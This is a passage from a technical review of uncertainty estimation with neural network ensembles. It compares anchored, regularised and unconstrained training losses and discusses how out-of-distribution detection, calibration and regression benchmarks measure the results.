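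- Corrupted images, such as blurred photographs. The true class is still known, so one can measure how accuracy and confidence fall together as the damage increases.
- Random noise, which belongs to no class. Recognising noise is usually easy, so success means little, but high confidence on noise is a clear warning.

The choice of held-out class can decide the result. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between those features did barely better than chance. Aeroplanes would probably have been easier to detect if the network had been trained on cats, dogs and trucks, so the test is worth repeating with different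 classes held out.

It isn't clear that an ensemble should flag corrupted images as out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a standard benchmark, counts them as in-distribution because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. The aim for such images is confidence that falls along with accuracy.

A comparison of losses can also include inputs designed to test the free weights directly. For handwritten digits, one can add ink to the corners that are blank in every training image. Anchored members should then disagree more than regularised ones. This checks whether the mechanism works in a real network, but the extra uncertainty is not necessarily useful, because a person would still read a 7 with a mark in the corner as a 7. The test also favours the anchored loss by design, and it can't replace natural OOD images.

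### Near and far inputs

Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs are clearly different from it. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets also differ in the kind of image. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the newer version uses other photographs of objects as near-OOD inputs and images of digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD inputs.

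An average over near-OOD and far-OOD inputs can hide opposite results for the two groups. DDU, a single-network method, scores inputs by how common their internal features are in the training data. In the *probly* benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, its AUROC on ImageNet was lower than an ordinary network's for near-OOD images (0.681 against 0.777) but higher for far-OOD images (0.798 against 0.779).

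The labels "near" and "far" are rough guides to difficulty. Zhang and colleagues could not easily divide the ImageNet test sets by meaning, because ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. In the *probly* results, a deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.717 on one near-OOD set and 0.849 on the other. The second score is higher than the ensemble's score on either far-OOD set. A careful comparison therefore gives the result for each data set as well as the two group averages.

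### What each measure misses

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence share | Fraction of inputs whose top class has a probability of at least 90% | Any change that does not cross 90%; confidence on familiar inputs, unless reported too |
| Predictive entropy | Entropy of the averaged class probabilities | Whether the uncertainty comes from ambiguity or from lack of data |
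| Mutual information | Predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy | Unfamiliar inputs on which all members make the same prediction |
| AUROC | Probability that a random OOD input is scored as more uncertain than a random in-distribution one | Whether the probabilities themselves are sensible |
| False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate | Fraction of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs | Results at every other threshold |
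| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | Average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome | Inputs with no correct class; whether a bad score comes from poor accuracy or poor confidence |
| Calibration error | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones |
| Distance from a reference posterior | Divergence from the predictions of a Gaussian process or a long sampling run | Whether the prior behind the reference is suitable |

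AUROC and the false-positive rate measure how well a score separates two groups of inputs, so they depend on which score is used. Hofman and colleagues kept the same CIFAR-10 ensembles and changed only the formula for epistemic uncertainty. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 images was 0.901 with mutual information, 0.893 with a similar formula based on squared differences between probabilities, and 0.799 with one based on the members' top classes. The last formula gives zero whenever all members choose the same class, which they do for most inputs from either dataset. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found mutual information the most reliable of three such formulas on CIFAR-10, but notes that this can depend on the shift and the test set-up.

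Mutual information also depends on the number of members, $M$. It can't exceed $\ln M$, which is 1.61 nats for five members, however strongly they disagree. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) describes entropy-based splits of uncertainty as unreliable in small ensembles and discusses an alternative, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of members. For the three disagreeing members in the first section, the pairwise average is 0.879, while the mutual information is 0.245. The pairwise average requires 20 comparisons for five members and 9,900 for a hundred. With either measure, the ensembles being compared should have the same number of members.

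### Lower confidence is not better detection

Suppose an ensemble gives these probabilities to its top class on four in-distribution inputs and four OOD inputs:

| | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.95, 0.92, 0.91, 0.70 | 0.93, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 |
| Every value reduced by 0.1 | 0.85, 0.82, 0.81, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 |

In the first row, the high-confidence share is 3/4 on in-distribution inputs and 1/4 on OOD inputs. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one OOD and one in-distribution input, in which the OOD input has the lower confidence. The OOD input at 0.93 is below only one in-distribution input, and the other three OOD inputs are below all four in-distribution inputs. The AUROC is therefore 13/16, or 0.81.

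In the second row, both high-confidence shares are zero. The OOD column alone shows only that overconfidence fell from 1/4 to zero, but the ensemble has also stopped being confident on familiar inputs. The order of the eight inputs is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 13/16 and the ensemble is no better at telling the two groups apart.

Matching the cutoff on in-distribution data avoids this problem. Each ensemble's cutoff is the confidence that three quarters of the in-distribution inputs reach, and the result is the fraction of OOD inputs that also reach it. The cutoff is 0.91 in the first row and 0.81 in the second, and in both rows one in four OOD inputs reaches it.

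The false-positive rate needs a similar check, because researchers define it in two ways. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class and set the threshold to catch at least 95% of them. In the first row, that means catching all four, including the one at 0.93. This also flags the in-distribution inputs at 0.92, 0.91 and 0.70, so the rate is 75%. Li and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so they set the threshold to accept 95% of those and count the OOD inputs that are also accepted. On the same data, only the OOD input at 0.93 is accepted, so the rate is 25%.

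None of these figures reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 5% of familiar inputs raises about 50 false alarms for each OOD input it catches.

### Measures that need an answer or a reference

NLL and calibration error require known outcomes, so they suit corrupted images and regression better than inputs from new classes. A digit classifier's accuracy on letters is zero, so its calibration error equals its average confidence, which can't fall below 10% with ten classes. NLL is undefined for letters because none of the ten probabilities belongs to the correct answer.

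An uninformative forecast can also have a low calibration error. If two classes are equally common, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 on every input is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. NLL would reveal this, but a single confident mistake can dominate the average. Giving the true class a probability of 0.001 results in a loss of 6.9 nats, ten times the loss from giving it 0.5.

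The most direct way to test whether an ensemble approximates its intended posterior is to compare it with a Gaussian process or a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run. This is practical only for small problems, and the result depends on which inputs are used for the comparison. In the earlier model with four observations, anchoring gave a fifth of the correct variance at both the familiar input $(1,0)$ and the unfamiliar input $(10,0)$. Once the noise variance of 1 is added, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's forecast and the exact one is 0.005 nats at the familiar input and 0.34 at the unfamiliar one. An average over familiar test data would therefore miss nearly all of the error. The Monte Carlo run also needs checking, because if it stays near one peak of the posterior, it is a poor reference for an ensemble whose members reach several.

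### Making the comparison fair

Ideally, the ensembles would differ only in their loss. This is hard to arrange because a penalty also changes accuracy and confidence on in-distribution inputs.

It is easy to mistake better accuracy for better uncertainty estimates. Hofman and colleagues tested active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses the inputs whose labels it will learn from next. Deep ensembles clearly beat single networks on CIFAR-10. But an ensemble trained on randomly chosen images matched a single network that chose its images by a strong uncertainty rule, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from more accurate predictions.

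Losses can rarely be matched exactly on accuracy, so it is more informative to train each one with several penalty strengths and plot in-distribution error against the OOD measure. One loss is better if it gives a better OOD result at the same in-distribution error. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) used such a plot for ensembles made by randomly altering one trained network. The random changes alone damaged predictions on in-distribution inputs. A correction that kept those predictions nearly unchanged from the original network gave lower NLL on far-OOD inputs at comparable in-distribution error.

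Confidence on in-distribution inputs is easier to match across ensembles. One can raise each ensemble's averaged probabilities to the power $1/T$, rescale them to sum to one, and choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on in-distribution validation data. With $T=2$, for example, (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25). With more than two classes, this scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, so AUROC should be computed both before and after scaling.

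Each loss also needs the same amount of tuning. If one loss is tried with 50 settings and another only with its default, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning. This tuning must not use OOD test data, but in-distribution validation data can't determine the prior variance of free weights. Zhang and colleagues compromise by tuning on OOD images from classes that do not appear in the test. They note that earlier studies tuned on the test images themselves. The tuning images for their CIFAR-10 experiments still come from the same collection as one of the near-OOD test sets, so a stricter comparison would use tuning images from a different source.

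Results should come from several seeds, and each repeat of an ensemble requires training a new set of members. Comparing three losses, with three repeats of a five-member ensemble for each, requires 45 networks. Giving corresponding members the same starting weights and order of examples under every loss removes some of the chance variation. The number of test images also matters. With 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 out-of-distribution images, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01 from the random selection of images, although ensembles tested on the same images share much of this error.

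Every loss needs a single-network baseline trained the same way and tested before and after temperature scaling. Otherwise, a gain from the penalty or from rescaling could be mistaken for a gain from disagreement among ensemble members.

### What benchmarks find for plain ensembles

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published an influential comparison of uncertainty methods under changes in the data. Gillis and colleagues cite it for the finding that deep ensembles often outperformed approximate Bayesian methods under such changes. The study did not compare ensembles trained with different losses.

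OpenOOD v1.5 later standardised the image tests. It covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, removes OOD images whose classes overlap with the training data, and includes a harder setting in which corrupted and restyled images count as in-distribution. No method performed best on every data set, and all of them performed poorly in the harder setting.

The *probly* benchmark follows a similar protocol. Its authors averaged AUROC over three runs and used mutual information as the ensemble's uncertainty score:

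| Training data | OOD group | Single network | Single network, temperature-scaled | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Near | 0.777 | 0.788 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.779 | 0.803 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.928 |

The ensemble beat the unscaled single network in every row, but some of the gains were small. Temperature scaling, which needs no extra networks, did slightly better than the ensemble on near-OOD ImageNet images and achieved over half of the ensemble's gain on far-OOD ones. On far-OOD CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble's gain of 0.016 was about as large as the single network's standard deviation of 0.014 between runs. The ensemble's clearest gain was on near-OOD CIFAR-10 images.

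Switching to the credal wrapper's uncertainty score raised the results further, to 0.918 and 0.952 on the two CIFAR-10 groups. The wrapper turns the members' predictions into an upper and a lower probability for each class and measures uncertainty from these ranges. For far-OOD images, the choice of score therefore mattered more than using an ensemble instead of a single network.

Both image networks were trained with weight decay, so these results apply to regularised ensembles and give no evidence about unconstrained or anchored ones. The ImageNet network also started from pretrained weights. If the ensemble members shared that starting point, they probably differed less than members trained from scratch, which might explain part of the smaller gain on near-OOD images.

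### Whether OOD detection tests epistemic uncertainty

Many papers use OOD detection to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty in general. The reasoning is that a network has learned least about inputs unlike its training data, so a good estimate should be highest on those inputs. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), for example, calls strong OOD detection an indication of a good epistemic uncertainty representation.

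Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Uncertainty concerns which known label fits an input, rather than whether the input came from a different distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may reasonably be unsure which label applies. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar photographs with OOD ones, uncertainty scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which they had never trained on, as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 image networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of OOD images.

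They add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, while OOD inputs remain just as unusual. To illustrate this, they trained an approximately Bayesian last layer on the features of an existing network. As they added data, the layer got worse at detecting OOD inputs, and its performance approached that of a single MAP estimate.

This argument applies to weights that additional data can determine, but not to free weights like $\theta_2$, whose posterior variance stays the same no matter how many such examples are added. A last layer fitted to the features of a well-trained network probably has few free weights.

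Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the mismatch precise. The best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio

$$\frac{p_\text{ood}(x)}{p_\text{id}(x)}$$

where $p_\text{ood}$ and $p_\text{id}$ are the probability densities of OOD and in-distribution inputs. The labels do not appear in it. The ratio also changes with the choice of OOD data, so no score computed from the training data alone can be best for every test.

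They propose measuring regret instead, meaning the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect model would avoid. Suppose 60% of people label a picture "cat" and 40% label it "dog". Under NLL, a model that predicts (0.9, 0.1) has a regret of 0.31 nats. A model that predicts (0.6, 0.4) is still uncertain, but its regret is zero because the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. For an ideal Bayesian model, mutual information equals the expected regret under the model's own posterior.

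To measure regret, Paplhám and colleagues used data sets in which several people had labelled each image. Each CIFAR-10 test image had about fifty labels. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well each identified high-regret images and by how well each detected OOD inputs, then measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means they are identical. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.18 for near-OOD inputs and 0.04 for far-OOD inputs. On a data set of faces labelled with apparent ages, it was 0.64 and 0.47. The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings agreed more closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on the faces.

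The low correlations show that the two tests measure different abilities, but regret cannot fully replace the other test. It requires many labels per image, and Paplhám and colleagues measured it on ordinary test images, so a method could do well on regret and still be overconfident about letters.

Other recent papers take intermediate positions. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) keeps the OOD test and acknowledges the objection without claiming to resolve it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects the test as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in its own experiments, where all test images come from the training distribution, but still reports OOD results for interested readers.

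The objection is convincing against using AUROC as a general score for epistemic uncertainty estimates. It is weaker when the goal is to flag unfamiliar inputs, because AUROC then measures performance on the task itself, and the test is valid for the kinds of input it contains. Researchers should compare anchoring's posterior with a reference posterior if they claim it is better, and report detection results if they claim that anchoring flags unfamiliar inputs better.

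### Calibration on familiar data may not carry over

Matching confidence on in-distribution data makes a comparison fairer, but it does not make the uncertainty accurate on out-of-distribution data. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*. They trained ensembles of five networks to predict material properties, excluding all compounds containing fluorine or, in a separate test, iron.

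Leaving fluorine compounds out of training raised a single network's average error in predicting their formation energy from 0.036 to 1.091 electronvolts per atom. Leaving out iron compounds raised the error on those compounds only from 0.037 to 0.064. So excluding a category from training doesn't necessarily make it hard for a network to predict.

Dale and colleagues adjusted the ensembles' uncertainties to match the errors on familiar compounds, then applied the same adjustment to the omitted compounds, where it improved calibration in some cases and worsened it in others.

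They then used the uncertainties for active learning, adding the most uncertain of the omitted compounds to the training data. For formation energy with fluorine compounds, random selection did as well or better until the networks had received 20% of the available compounds. With iron compounds, the uncalibrated ensemble uncertainties beat random selection on average, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Calibrated uncertainties generally did not reduce the amount of data needed. One of the two calibration methods mostly rescaled the uncertainties, which doesn't change their order, so it could hardly affect which compounds the ensemble chose. Random forests and boosted decision trees showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the data.

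## What experiments comparing the three losses found

Pearce and colleagues (2020) compared the three losses on clothing images, film reviews and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each loss, they trained ensembles of five networks and measured how often the ensembles gave one class a probability of at least 90% on unfamiliar inputs. The anchored ensembles did so least often on most kinds of unfamiliar input. Their advantage over the regularised ensembles was large on noise, but small or absent on classes left out of training.

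### Clothing images

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Pearce and colleagues left out sneakers and trousers and trained on 48,000 images from the other eight classes. Each network had three layers of 100 ReLU units and trained for 30 epochs. They repeated the comparison with five random seeds. In the table, every row after the first gives the average high-confidence share.

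| | Single regularised network | Unconstrained ensemble | Regularised ensemble | Anchored ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.8% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Training images | 0.660 | 0.733 | 0.634 | 0.631 |
| Held-out classes | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.429 | 0.452 |
| CIFAR photographs | 0.143 | 0.301 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| MNIST digits | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Distorted clothing | 0.429 | 0.364 | 0.342 | 0.246 |
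| Noise | 0.364 | 0.045 | 0.143 | 0.006 |

The regularised and anchored ensembles were about equally confident on their training images, so their results on other images are easy to compare. A rule that flags every image whose top probability is below 90% would flag 37% of the training images with either ensemble. The same rule would flag 93.5% of the CIFAR photographs with the anchored ensemble and 88.5% with the regularised one. The corresponding figures are 99.4% and 85.7% for noise, and 55% and 57% for the held-out classes. Flagging 37% of familiar images is too strict for most purposes, and the paper doesn't report AUROC or results at other thresholds.

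The unconstrained ensemble was the most accurate and the most confident on training images. Its high share on CIFAR photographs may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to be confident. That tendency can't explain why it beat the regularised ensemble on noise. With the same 90% rule, the unconstrained ensemble would flag only 27% of the training images but 95.5% of the noise. Similarly, the free weights in the linear model keep some spread under the unconstrained loss but none under the regularised one.

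Training several networks often reduced overconfidence more than anchoring them did. On the MNIST digits, going from one regularised network to five more than halved the share of high-confidence predictions, and anchoring then reduced it by a smaller amount. Noise was an exception, because anchoring removed nearly all of the regularised ensemble's remaining overconfidence.

### Why the kind of unfamiliar input matters

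The averages for held-out classes, distorted clothing and noise hide large differences. The appendix reports the individual tests and also gives the predictive entropy.

| Test images | Share, regularised | Share, anchored | Entropy, regularised | Entropy, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneakers | 0.589 | 0.578 | 0.365 | 0.327 |
| Trousers | 0.269 | 0.325 | 0.707 | 0.623 |
| Rotated clothing | 0.556 | 0.497 | 0.564 | 0.624 |
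| Upside-down clothing | 0.256 | 0.215 | 0.807 | 0.868 |
| Inverted clothing | 0.213 | 0.025 | 1.014 | 1.098 |
| CIFAR photographs | 0.115 | 0.065 | 1.239 | 1.251 |
| MNIST digits | 0.072 | 0.041 | 1.161 | 1.295 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.112 | 0.006 | 1.048 | 1.238 |
| Sparse noise | 0.174 | 0.006 | 0.919 | 1.191 |

Anchoring had its largest effect on inverted clothing and the two kinds of noise. Inverting an image turns its black background white, which lights up pixels that are dark in most training images, and noise also lights up pixels in unusual places. The training data barely constrain the weights attached to these pixels, so anchored members can respond to them differently. A sneaker mostly lights up the same pixels as the sandals and ankle boots that stayed in the training set. Predictions for sneakers therefore depend mainly on weights that the data have largely determined, for which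 anchoring in theory leaves too little variance. This explanation fits the pattern but remains untested, because Pearce and colleagues did not measure how much the weakly constrained weights contributed.

The results for held-out classes are too noisy to show that anchoring made them worse. For trousers, the shares of 0.269 and 0.325 have standard errors of 0.020 and 0.037, so the difference could easily be chance. For sneakers, the difference is much smaller than either standard error. The standard errors reflect only variation between random seeds, not how the results would change if the experimenters had held out bags or dresses instead.

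Anchoring looks less effective when measured by entropy than by the share of high-confidence predictions. On CIFAR photographs, it cut that share by 43% but barely changed the entropy. On inverted clothing, it cut the share by 88% but raised the entropy by only 8%. So anchoring removed many extremely confident predictions without making the ensemble much less certain on average. If the entropies are in nats, the maximum for eight classes is 2.08, and the anchored ensemble reached only about 60% of that even on noise.

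The choice of measure also affects the comparison between the other two losses. On Gaussian noise, the regularised ensemble made more extreme mistakes, with a high-confidence share of 0.112 against 0.042 for the unconstrained ensemble. But it was no more confident on average, as the entropies were almost the same (1.048 and 1.036). On sparse noise, the unconstrained ensemble was less confident by both measures.

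### Film reviews

The second test used 25,000 film reviews from IMDb, which the networks classified as positive or negative. Each network had a vocabulary of 6,000 words and represented each word by 20 learned numbers. It detected patterns in groups of three words and passed the results to a layer of 200 units. Pearce and colleagues again averaged five runs.

The ensembles were tested on Reuters news stories and on three kinds of nonsense text: one random word repeated, a string of random words, and a string drawn only from the 100 rarest words in the vocabulary.

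| | Single regularised network | Unconstrained ensemble | Regularised ensemble | Anchored ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.3% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Training reviews | 0.637 | 0.670 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| Reuters news | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| One repeated word | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.075 |
| Random words | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.061 |
| Random rare words | 0.326 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.009 |

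The last two rows help check the role of free weights. Both use strings of random words, and they differ mainly in how often the networks saw those words in training. Anchoring lowered the high-confidence share by 20% for ordinary random words and by 84% for rare ones. The numbers that represent a word affect the training loss only through reviews that contain it. If the word is rare, the data constrain those numbers loosely, and anchored members can keep different values for them.

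On the Reuters stories, the regularised and anchored ensembles had nearly the same share, roughly half that of the unconstrained ensemble, so having a penalty mattered much more here than where it pulled the weights. These stories are the only natural text among the four tests and are probably the closest to what a deployed classifier would receive.

### CIFAR-10 photographs

For CIFAR-10, Pearce and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 8.7 million weights on eight classes, leaving out ships and dogs, and averaged the results over three runs. They made the scrambled images by rearranging the pixels in each row. The noise images contained a few isolated pixels with extreme values.

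| | Single regularised network | Unconstrained ensemble | Regularised ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Anchored ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.0% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| Training images | 0.671 | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.567 | 0.549 |
| Ships and dogs | 0.466 | 0.330 | 0.296 | 0.258 | 0.256 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.440 | 0.208 | 0.219 | 0.184 | 0.119 |
| MNIST | 0.540 | 0.275 | 0.188 | 0.149 | 0.145 |
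| Scrambled | 0.459 | 0.175 | 0.106 | 0.134 | 0.122 |
| Inverted | 0.324 | 0.209 | 0.153 | 0.136 | 0.124 |
| Noise | 0.948 | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.118 | 0.161 |

As on Fashion-MNIST, anchoring had its largest effect on noise. It lowered the share there by 80% compared with the regularised loss. The regularised ensemble was again more confident on noise than the unconstrained one, by a wider margin than on Fashion-MNIST.

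The result was different on the held-out classes, ships and dogs, where the anchored ensemble had the lowest share among the three five-member ensembles, 13% below the regularised one. It was also 5% less confident on its training images, which may account for part of the gap. The results on the two image data sets suggest that anchoring has at most a modest effect on new classes that resemble the old ones.

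The regularised ensemble gave one class an average probability of at least 90% on 59.8% of the noise images. The average of five members can reach 90% only if every member gives that class at least 50%, because four members at 100% contribute only 80 points. All five members therefore chose the same class on at least 59.8% of the noise images. A single regularised network was highly confident on 94.8% of the noise images, so averaging helped only where the members disagreed or were less confident.

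### Problems with the comparison

The CIFAR-10 ensembles trained for 15 epochs with the unconstrained loss, 30 with the regularised loss and 25 with the anchored loss. Pearce and colleagues chose these lengths so that the ensembles would have roughly similar accuracy and confidence on training data. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, but the ensembles now differ in training time as well as loss. The researchers lowered the learning rate after 10 epochs and again after 20, so the unconstrained networks never trained at the lowest rate, while the anchored networks trained at it for five epochs and the regularised networks for ten.

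According to the paper, this amounts to early stopping for the unconstrained ensemble, which would probably have looked worse after 30 epochs because of saturation. The table therefore compares anchoring with an unconstrained ensemble that already had some protection against overconfidence.

The tests also do not include single networks trained with the unconstrained or anchored losses. Anchoring could lower an ensemble's confidence by making its members disagree, or by making each member less confident on its own, which would not require an ensemble. Mutual information would help separate these two effects, but Pearce and colleagues report only the share of high-confidence predictions and, for Fashion-MNIST, the predictive entropy.

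For the image and text tests, the paper's appendix lists the optimiser, learning rate and batch size but not the prior variances, which set the strength of the penalties. Readers therefore can't tell how strong the penalties were, or whether the regularised ensemble would have done better with a different one. The paper describes tuning in detail only for the regression tests.

With only three runs and no standard errors, small differences in the CIFAR-10 results mean little. Doubling the anchored ensemble from five members to ten raised its share of extremely confident predictions on noise from 0.118 to 0.161. Extra members should normally reduce extreme confidence, so chance is a likely explanation for the rise. The regularised ensemble's lead on scrambled images, 0.106 against 0.134, is smaller than this rise, so it is weak evidence that the regularised loss suits such images better.

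The main result on noise is too large on both image data sets for random variation to explain, but its practical value is less certain. The sparse noise changed about four of the 784 pixels in a Fashion-MNIST image to 50, far above the normal input range. Inputs this extreme are a good test of how networks extrapolate, but a simple check on pixel values would catch them without an ensemble.

### Regression benchmarks

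Pearce and colleagues also tested anchored ensembles on ten standard regression data sets. Each ensemble had five networks with one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 units for the two largest data sets. For most data sets, they averaged results over 20 random splits, training on 90% of the data and testing on the rest.

The table gives the NLL (lower is better) for anchored and deep ensembles, and orders the data sets by their estimated noise. It does not compare the three losses. The deep ensemble figures come from the earlier paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, whose networks also learned a separate noise variance for each input, while the anchored ensembles assumed the same noise for every input.

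| Data set | Noise variance | Deep ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Gaussian process | Single regularised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0000001 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Naval | 0.0000001 | −5.63 | −7.17 | −10.05 | −6.58 |
| Yacht | 0.0000001 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Kin8nm | 0.02 | −1.20 | −1.09 | −1.22 | −1.17 |
| Power | 0.05 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 2.80 | 2.86 |
| Concrete | 0.05 | 3.06 | 2.97 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
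| Boston | 0.08 | 2.41 | 2.52 | 2.45 | 2.70 |
| Protein | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Song | 0.7 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.59 |

The anchored ensembles clearly beat the deep ensembles on the three data sets with almost no noise. Pearce and colleagues suggest that uncertainty between training points matters more on such data, and that anchoring captures it well. They claim the best results among published methods on these three. But on Energy, a form of probabilistic backpropagation scored 1.01 and the anchored ensemble scored 0.96 with a standard error of 0.13, so the two are effectively tied.

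On the noisier data sets, disagreement between members made little difference to NLL. The single network in the last column used the same variance for every prediction, yet its NLL on Protein, Wine and Song was within 0.05 of the anchored ensemble's. The deep ensemble had its largest lead on Song, where learning how the noise varies may have helped, but the Song figures come from a single split.

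The single network's most surprising result was on Energy, where it scored 0.57 and the five anchored networks scored 0.96. The ensemble's predictions were actually more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 0.35 against 0.40, so the problem was its variances. With a normal forecast and a constant variance, the best possible NLL is

$$\ln(\text{RMSE}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

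For an error of 0.35, this is about 0.37. The ensemble would therefore have scored much better with a well-chosen constant in place of its members' disagreement. The small number of members was part of the problem, since the ensemble of ten scored 0.52, slightly better than the single network.

Pearce and colleagues question the benchmarks because a method with constant variance did well on them, which should not happen in a test of uncertainty. The benchmarks also use random splits, so their test points come from the training distribution and provide little evidence of how a method handles unfamiliar inputs.

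Network size also affected the results. Adding a second hidden layer of 50 units to each anchored network, with the same prior variances, improved the NLL on nine of the ten data sets. On Kin8nm, the anchored ensemble's NLL fell from −1.09, which was worse than the deep ensemble's, to −1.25, which was better. Small differences between methods in the table could therefore come from the architecture instead of the loss.

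### Control tasks

Pearce and colleagues (2018) found that anchoring gave no gain over a regular ensemble on Cart Pole, a simulated pole-balancing task. Ten networks predicted the future reward of each action, and the program chose each action with a probability equal to the chance that it was the better one. The comparison averaged five training runs of 1,000 episodes. The number of networks also had little effect.

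This experiment is a weak test of anchoring, because the task was easy and had no noise. A single network that explored by making random moves gained about as much total reward as the anchored ensemble, although it learned less steadily. The anchored ensemble stayed uncertain about states the program would rarely encounter, but this didn't lead to a higher total reward.

The 2020 experiments used a harder version of the task in which the program first has to swing the pole up. Networks learned to predict the next state, and the program used their predictions to plan 25 steps ahead. Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the states, with variances of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. At the lowest noise level, all the ensembles performed about equally. They all got worse as the noise increased, but the anchored ensemble's performance fell the least, followed by the unconstrained ensemble's.

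These results fit the idea that anchoring helps by preventing networks from fitting noise. The comparison across noise levels is better evidence for this than the contrast with the 2018 paper, because the two papers used different tasks and learning methods. The paper reports these results only as learning curves, without an exact size for anchoring's advantage.

A third experiment trained five anchored networks to control a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube to a goal. After 40,000 episodes, the ensemble was confident when the cube and goal were in common positions, and uncertain about every action when the goal was in a position that had never come up in training. Pearce and colleagues show one example of each case and no other type of ensemble. The experiment therefore shows that anchored ensembles can recognise an unusual situation, but not whether other ensembles can too.

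### Tests in other settings

Later work has also used anchored ensembles for regression with gaps in the data and for anomaly detection. These studies generally test whether anchored ensembles are useful alongside other methods, rather than how the three losses compare.

Lorsung studied several regression methods, including bootstrap and anchored ensembles, and added a test that the standard benchmarks lack. Lorsung removed a range of values of one input from the training data, such as mid-range cement contents in a data set on concrete, then divided the average epistemic uncertainty inside the gap by the average outside it. A good method should give a ratio above 1. Lorsung notes, following Yao and colleagues (2019), that test likelihood cannot replace this ratio, because it measures how well the uncertainty matches the variation in outcomes, not whether the uncertainty reveals where data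 are scarce.

In a simpler one-dimensional test, Lorsung found that every method except MC dropout closely matched a Gaussian process. Real data were harder, and a gap in the number of rooms in the Boston housing data was especially difficult to detect. A gap in one input may be hard to detect when the other inputs still resemble the training data, much as the held-out clothing resembled the images used to train the image networks.

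Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, list anchored ensembling among several ways to obtain networks for detecting anomalies. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unusual. Yong and Brintrup convert the error of each network $m$ into a probability $p_m$ that the input is an anomaly. They then split the total uncertainty about that judgement into two parts:

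$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability. If three networks give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the parts are 0.143 and 0.107, which add up to 0.25, the largest possible total. A single network always has an epistemic part of zero.

A high $\bar p$ means that the input is probably an anomaly, while a high total uncertainty means that this judgement may be wrong. OOD tests often combine these two questions. Yong and Brintrup test the uncertainty by letting the detector withhold its least certain judgements and measuring whether the remaining ones are more accurate. They report that the approach was effective on benchmark data and on two manufacturing data sets, one for monitoring equipment condition and one for inspecting product quality.

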